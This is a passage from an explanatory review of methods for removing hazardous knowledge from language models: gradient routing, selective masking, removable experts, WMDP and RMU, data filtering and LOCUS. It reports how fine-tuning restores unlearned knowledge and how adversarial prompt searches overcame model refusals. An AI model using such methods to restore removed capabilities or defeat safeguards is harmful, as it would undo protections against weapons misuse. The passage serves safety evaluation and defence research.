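Deeb and Roger's design could show whether erasing a fact where the model stores it makes the fact harder to recover. They could again train the birth years into the first half of the layers, then unlearn them in the first half of one copy and the second half of another, stopping when both copies had lost the same amount of accuracy. After retraining both copies on some of the years, they could compare how many of the other years each copy recovered. If the copy edited in the first half recovered far fewer, that would be evidence that the edit's location matters.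 If both recovered similar numbers, that would suggest that the unlearning method had suppressed the facts even in the layers that stored them.

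## Placing a concept in chosen weights during training

Most of the erasures described so far begin with a trained model in which nobody knows for certain where the concept is. A developer could avoid the search by choosing part of the model before training, making the model learn the concept there, and deleting that part afterwards. LACUNA's masks confined facts in a similar way, but the purpose was to test existing erasers, whereas here confining the concept is part of erasing it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) note that models quickly relearn concepts that researchers have pruned from them. They suggest that this may be because it is hard to identify exactly which part of a trained network performs a task.

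### Gradient routing

When a model makes a prediction in training, an error signal travels backwards from the output through the layers and determines how much each weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies this signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the training example:

signal passed back = α × ordinary signal.

With α = 1, training proceeds as usual. With α = 0, the example can't change any weights through that point. The model still uses all its parts to make the prediction, so the method restricts only what each part learns.

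Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They targeted any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, limiting or reversing what the original neurons in those layers learned from selected words in the target stories. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

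When only some of the target stories had labels, this method removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as more text was routed. When every target story had a label, leaving them all out was the removal method that best withstood retraining.

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routed 20 virology-related words into 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone was not selective. Virology text was affected more than general text only after 32 steps of repair on general text and some retraining on two virology passages. The loss was then still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

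### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The main experiment had the set-up that they went on to copy, with Wikipedia as the training text, biology as the target, and one attention head and 64 MLP units reserved for biology in each block. That is about 2% of a block's weights. Each article then received one of three treatments:

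| Article | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Uses all weights | Discards updates to the other weights | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as not biology | Sets reserved weights to zero | Normal | Other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Normal | All |

The first treatment keeps labelled biology out of the rest of the model. The second trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that removing them does less harm. A random 10% of the non-biology articles received the second treatment, and the other 90% counted as unlabelled. After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

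The original form of gradient routing blocks the error signal partway, which also distorts the updates to weights further back. SGTM calculates every update as usual, then discards some of them. In the biology experiment, SGTM balanced forgetting and retention better than the original form.

### Forgetting biology

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives compute penalties, where 38% means that an ordinary model would do equally well with 38% less training compute. Some of the filtered models' penalties are negative because these models trained for the same number of steps as the others, and so trained on more general text.

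| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM's model was as good on biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues adjusted the overall probability of each token before measuring this, so the result doesn't just reflect a model that had stopped using biological words.

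But the deletion accounts for only part of the 99%. Even with the reserved weights in place, the penalty on biology was 85%, so the model had never learned the subject well. A looser version reserved 256 MLP units and also let biology articles change the embeddings and part of every MLP. Its penalty was 30% before deletion but only 88% afterwards, which was lower than with either filter. The model learned less biology when the subject was confined more tightly. That would be a problem for a developer who also wants a fully capable version for trusted users, though perhaps not for one who wants only the version without biology.

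To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. The model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, the weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model each took 350. Many relearning tests don't include a comparison with models like the filtered ones, which never trained on the biology articles.

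SGTM's model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, which had the same loss on general text. SGTM's model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

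### Absorption

If developers have labels good enough to route biology, they could use the same labels to filter it out. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. An article about a hospital may explain how a virus reproduces, and a filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Cloud and colleagues propose that a routed model handles such text better because of an effect they call absorption:

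1. The labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part.
2. These features also help to predict related examples that have no label.
3. The model then makes smaller errors on those examples, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same thing.

In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" into a single position of the residual stream. The words the model then associated most strongly with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The second step of absorption requires the reserved part and the rest of the network to work on the same example. Consistent with this, they found no absorption in a design that used separate modules for the target and for everything else.

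Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million weights that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the target, and they deliberately left some of it unlabelled:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

With 144 million unlabelled tokens, the model kept about as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards. These figures may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues didn't adjust the token probabilities as they had for biology, so some of the apparent forgetting could be the superficial kind that the adjustment is meant to exclude.

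Direct evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that, without masking, Spanish text would have changed a trained model's reserved weights much more than English text would have, but both languages would have changed the other weights by similar amounts. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

Absorption may also explain the damage to medicine and chemistry. With the weak filter, a model loses about 7% on these subjects just from not being trained on the biology articles. SGTM's model lost 38%, although it was trained on every medical article. Shilov and colleagues consider this the intended result, because the reserved weights had absorbed biology from the medical articles and the deletion removed it. But the reserved weights could equally have absorbed medicine that merely resembles biology. An average loss over whole articles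 can't distinguish these explanations, but scoring the biological passages separately from the rest would help tell them apart.

### A removable part for each source

SGTM requires the developer to name the target before training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead make every source of training text removable. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Its MLP layers have 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model trains on that article.

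Training sorts facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without labels. Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's sinks receive far less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first. After that, the shared neurons receive little further training signal for those facts, and any trace of them there fades. Facts that recur across many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

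To make a model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Both models mostly lacked the facts found only in the article, but still had facts that also appeared elsewhere or that the retrained model could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

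They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks switched off, it relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never been trained on them, whereas fine-tuning undid NPO's unlearning within 10 steps. General ability didn't suffer. The model averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model, though both scored close to chance on one of the four.

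Switching off sinks only suppresses the article, because the weights trained on it are still in the model. Anyone who has the weights and knows the article's title could switch the sinks back on. The relearning result therefore applies to someone who can fine-tune the model but can't control its sinks, such as a customer of the developer's fine-tuning service.

Ghosal and colleagues say that zeroing an article's sinks would make the removal permanent, but about 75,000 articles (1.25%) share each sink. Erasing one article this way would remove an average of 1.25% of every other article's sinks, and 55 erasures would remove about half. An article's facts are in a distinctive combination of neurons, each of which is also used for other articles.

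Removing a source is also different from removing a concept. If the article "Horse" were removed, the model would keep whatever it had learned about horses from articles on cavalry, racing and farming. That is the right outcome when a publisher withdraws a text, but the model would still have the concept of a horse.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a small removable module to each MLP for every restricted subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up about 1% of the training text. At every size, removing modules from a single model gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data. At 2 billion weights and above, the researchers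 trained each kind of model only once.

Routing again worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the text, the GRAM model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model at 60% of its training compute. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model at 85%, so filtering had removed less of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

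Routing can also start after pretraining. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to unwanted behaviour in models with up to 32 billion weights. In their smallest models, flagging some forms of a behaviour was enough to suppress unflagged forms.

### Which meanings of "localized" does this satisfy?

These methods come closest to localizing a concept in the sense of "stored". Under SGTM, labelled biology articles could change only the reserved weights, so whatever the model learned from them is in those weights, but biology learned from unlabelled text could also be in the others. GRAM does not strictly confine a subject to its module. In the tests with 800 million weights, text on a restricted subject also changed the rest of the model half the time, yet removing the module still worked about as well as filtering.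 Removal therefore seems to depend on whether the rest of the model can use what it learned without the module, and not only on which weights the text changed.

The reserved weights are an effective place to edit, but there may be others. Lee and colleagues could suppress planted facts equally well by changing different weights, and the same might be true of biology knowledge in an SGTM model.

The concept isn't carried in one place, because later layers can pick up what the reserved units add to the residual stream and pass it anywhere. Removing the concept also damages medicine and chemistry, so it isn't fully separable either. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing might improve the trade-off.

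The strongest evidence that SGTM removed the concept comes from the relearning tests, in which its model behaved much like one that had never trained on biology articles. The method lost the equivalent of 5% of training compute on general subjects (6% in another part of the paper) and more on related ones. It also requires developers to choose before training which concepts they might later need to remove.

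### Ordinarily trained models

Ordinary training doesn't discard updates as SGTM does, so these results show that a model can store a concept in one place, but not that models usually do.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. This routing may not be enough to divide the model's knowledge by concept. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed a single expert that the model normally used for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and found no reliable loss specific to that concept, though the model may have compensated for the missing expert. *EMO* (2026) reports that standard mixture-of-experts models break down when restricted to a subset of their experts, even for a narrow task, and concludes that a model has to learn modularity during training.

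In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to impose localization after pretraining. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer of a pretrained model, copied from the existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. They then delete the new experts and use RMU, an unlearning method, to target any hazardous knowledge that remains.

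In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. After further fine-tuning on general instructions, accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU alone. This comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back during the fine-tuning and deleted them again at the end, whereas someone who downloaded the public version would have to fine-tune it without them. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in its score across the models tested, so here too most of the damage was to related subjects.

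Results for another model, Intern-S2, show where the knowledge was. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, which was 83.4% originally.

| | New experts kept | New experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the RMU cleanup | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After the RMU cleanup | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Deleting equally many of the old experts at random left accuracy at 78.9%, so the new experts held something specific. But the model still scored 64.3% without the new experts, and 61.9% with them after the RMU cleanup had weakened everything else. Either the new experts or the rest of the model could therefore supply much of the knowledge without the other. The extra training and the deletion together removed about a third of the original model's accuracy above chance, and the RMU cleanup removed most of the rest. After the same fine-tuning on general instructions, Intern-S2's accuracy rose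 from 29.6% to 55.0%, the largest rebound among the three models Jin and colleagues tested.

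## What targeted edits can support in a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that a language model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and bases the case on a targeted edit. The argument might go like this:

1. Researchers located the weights that hold the dangerous knowledge.
2. They changed those weights.
3. Tests no longer elicit the knowledge.
4. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous capability.

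Causal tracing and activation patching show where a model carries knowledge, not which weights store it, so they support the first premise less than they seem to. Comparing the weights before and after the edit is enough to check the second premise, but it doesn't show whether the change was large enough. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, gradient ascent changed the right weights so slightly that the erased clause soon came back. Support for the third premise depends on how thorough the tests were.

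The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Other weights may hold the same knowledge, the tests may have missed a way to retrieve it, or a user may supply what the model has lost. A model can also pass the tests when the first premise is false, since Lee and colleagues suppressed planted facts just as well by changing the wrong weights. If a developer already has good test results, claiming that the edit was localized therefore adds little, unless editing knowledge at its source makes it harder to restore, which experiments have not yet settled.

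### Four claims a developer might make

"The model lacks the capability" can stand for several claims, which need different tests.

| Claim | Test | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge doesn't appear in ordinary use | Realistic questions in many wordings, formats and languages | Anyone who offers the model to the public |
| Determined prompting doesn't elicit it | Many attempts by people and programs that are trying to get it | A company that hosts a model and expects some hostile users |
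| It is costly to restore, even with access to the weights | Further training with a stated budget of data and computing power | A company that releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model |
| It is absent | All of these tests, with the results compared to those of a model that never learned it | Anyone who argues that the model is safe because it is incapable |

A company that hosts a model and keeps the weights private can screen what users ask, monitor the answers and repair weaknesses it finds. It loses these controls over copies of the model if it releases the weights, because anyone can modify a downloaded copy and nobody can recall it. A safety claim about a released model therefore has to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet.

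Absence is the strongest claim about a model's knowledge, but absent knowledge can still be easy to restore. For example, a single sentence in a prompt can supply a missing phone number. Absence guarantees only that restoring the knowledge takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it, which may be a lot for a large body of expert knowledge.

### WMDP and RMU

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has about 4,000 public multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. The researchers kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both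 before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

The same paper introduced the unlearning method now known as RMU, called CUT in an early version. It fine-tunes the MLPs in three adjacent layers to shift activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text nearly unchanged. CUT took the direction of the shift from the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", while RMU uses a random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this kind of method for disturbing activations without regard to which features they contain.

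Li, Pan and colleagues chose the layers by testing different ones for the best results. The edit is confined to a small part of the model, but its success is evidence only that those layers are a good place to edit.

In Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy on college biology barely changed, but accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the edit removed introductory knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep.

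They also tested whether the knowledge was still accessible. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps but got nothing useful from the unlearned version in 2,500 steps. This somewhat supports the claim about determined prompting, though the search covered only two questions. The unlearned model replied with gibberish, whereas a model that had never studied virology would presumably give a fluent wrong answer. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that much of the effect of such methods comes from adding noise when the model detects hazardous text, rather than from removing the knowledge.

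Li, Pan and colleagues designed the method for hosted models and didn't claim that the knowledge would be hard to restore. They reported that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the lost accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, and warned that relying on WMDP alone might create a "false sense of model safety".

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid having to locate dangerous knowledge in a model by never training the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in a later stage. Filtering took less than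 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers were suspicious of multiple-choice scores. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored at chance on it.

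To test how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the filtered knowledge, the researchers trained the models on biology papers related to the filtered topics, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after initial training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains a model to process harmful text in a way unrelated to how it originally did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the filtered topics.

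O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a lot. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data might be the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody has measured how much data someone would need to make a filtered model dangerous. Their result supports a claim that the knowledge is hard to restore, mainly because of the expertise required.

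Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked their own models each question with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. The researchers add that a model that must first find the dangerous text may not help much, because the user could find and read it too.

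Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of concept. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can display without specific knowledge.

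These models come closer to supporting a claim of absence than any of the edited models, and their developers didn't have to locate anything. They are also a useful baseline, as the filtered models were for SGTM.

### LOCUS

A more recent method makes detailed use of localization. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, start from pairs of prompts that share a topic, where one has a hazardous purpose and the other a harmless one. They score each part of the model by swapping its activations between the two:

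causal score = fall in s when the harmless activation replaces the hazardous one + β × rise in s when the hazardous activation replaces the harmless one.

Here s is how far the right answer's score exceeds the average score of the wrong answers, and β sets the weight of the second test. The first term measures whether the part is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient. The method, called LOCUS, then edits the highest-scoring parts:

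1. It finds the directions in which hazardous and harmless activations differ most.
2. It leaves out whatever those directions share with directions that matter for general ability, and suppresses the rest.
3. It trains the model further to lose the knowledge, changing only about 1% of the weights in the selected parts.

The causal scores give limited support to the premise about location. The top fifth of the parts accounted for about 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, and for 51% and 47% in two smaller models. Das and Roy conclude that the knowledge is concentrated but not "strictly localized". When they edited only a few parts, those chosen by causal score lowered WMDP accuracy more than the same number of random parts did, but this advantage shrank as they edited more. These results, like those from causal tracing, concern the parts active while the model answers.

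LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of its general ability. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general ability. Versions of LOCUS that targeted biology, cybersecurity or chemistry alone left the other two subjects nearly unchanged, which is a double dissociation between subjects that are fairly far apart. The general-ability tests were broad, such as MMLU, and had no separate score for virology, the subject that CUT had damaged most.

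An accuracy of 38.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, and more than a third of the original advantage over guessing remained. Some of the remaining advantage may come from shortcuts such as picking the longest answer.

In the main recovery test, every method started from about the same accuracy on WMDP, 40%. Accuracy rose under every method, both when the researchers pushed the activations back toward the hazardous direction and when they briefly retrained the models on the target subject. It rose more slowly after LOCUS, especially when the push was strong or the retraining was longer. In a separate test, the researchers used LoRA to retrain the models on 100 biology examples. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions, which was originally 64.8%.

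| Method | Before retraining | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient Difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Method that shifts activations | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about three quarters of what it had lost, and the other models had regained nearly everything. Das and Roy therefore claim to have delayed recovery, not to have deleted the capability.

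The recovery also casts doubt on evidence from probes. A linear probe scored about 31.5% in the layers that LOCUS had edited, down from more than 76%. An appendix presents this as a sign of erasure inside the model. But the knowledge came back after training on so few examples that much of it had probably survived in a form the probe couldn't detect.

The LOCUS study didn't apply the same retraining to a model that never knew the biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the models' WMDP scores often went up. They suspect that the documents helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. Some of the recovery after LOCUS could have the same cause. The LOCUS study also doesn't show that location slowed the recovery. Its tests with parts of the method removed measured forgetting and general ability, not recovery,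 so the choice of directions or the extra training could explain the slowdown.

### Maps that go out of date

A claim about where a concept is located describes a model at one moment, and developers often keep training. *Navigating by Old Maps*, by Chen and colleagues, tracked how important components shift during fine-tuning and tested whether a map of them made beforehand is still useful. The researchers trained only the 800 components that mattered most for arithmetic and compared the result with training 800 random ones. Both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. A map made after a full round of fine-tuning worked much better, but a developer can't have that map before fine-tuning.

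Hazardous knowledge seems to be an easier case. Unlearning WMDP's biology questions reduced accuracy to 26.4% when the edit targeted located components, 28.4% when it targeted random ones and 31.5% when it covered the whole model. The set of important MLP components also changed less than it did for a pattern-copying skill. The localization therefore stayed fairly accurate, but using it lowered accuracy on the questions by only two percentage points more than choosing components at random.

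A developer who fine-tunes a model after making a safety claim about it should repeat the tests. Repeating the localization is less important, because the claim depends on what people can get out of the model, and ordinary fine-tuning can change that even if the localization stays accurate.

### Harmful capabilities from harmless knowledge

The safety argument draws a conclusion about a model's capability from premises about its knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue that this gap is a basic obstacle to using unlearning for safety. A model that has lost everything it knew about attacking computer systems might still work out an attack from the ordinary programming knowledge it kept. Removing the programming knowledge too would ruin the model for most of its users. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that removing all high-school chemistry to rule out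 dangerous answers would probably be too broad.

Whether knowledge is dangerous often depends on who has it. A security engineer needs detailed descriptions of software flaws to fix them. Barez, Fu and colleagues add that a model may need the same knowledge to be safe, since without it the model can't recognize a type of flaw and may write it into someone's code. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to delete a person's data specifies what to remove.

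These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and their strength depends on the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues think the history of bioweapons programmes could be removed with little harm to medicine or defence, but that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

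The gap between knowledge and capability can also support the developer's safety claim, because a model that still has some dangerous knowledge may be unable to plan or carry out the many steps needed to use it. A high WMDP score therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. To find out whether an edited model can rebuild what it lost, testers have to give it whole tasks, along with the tools and documents a real user would have.

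### Suppression as one layer of defence

Suppression can still be useful. A company that hosts a model mainly needs it to withstand determined prompting, and can combine an edit with other defences. Suppose a filter on users' requests misses 5% of harmful attempts, and an edited model gives a useful answer to 10% of the harmful attempts it receives. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed. If the attempts that get past the filter are also the ones that defeat the edit, as many as 5% could succeed, and the edit would add nothing. Defences that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, so combining filtered training data with circuit breaking is promising.

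Hosting also offers a way to handle dual use. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved researchers use the original. O'Brien and colleagues note that a single model trained on filtered data could serve both groups. The model can still use information in its prompt, so a company could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. This ability is a weakness in a released model, because the company can't control what people put in the prompt.

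Public statements about these methods have sometimes been stronger than the evidence. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a scientific report produced for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that would help people make weapons. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has shown that the knowledge is absent, that it is hard to restore, or only that it doesn't appear in ordinary use.
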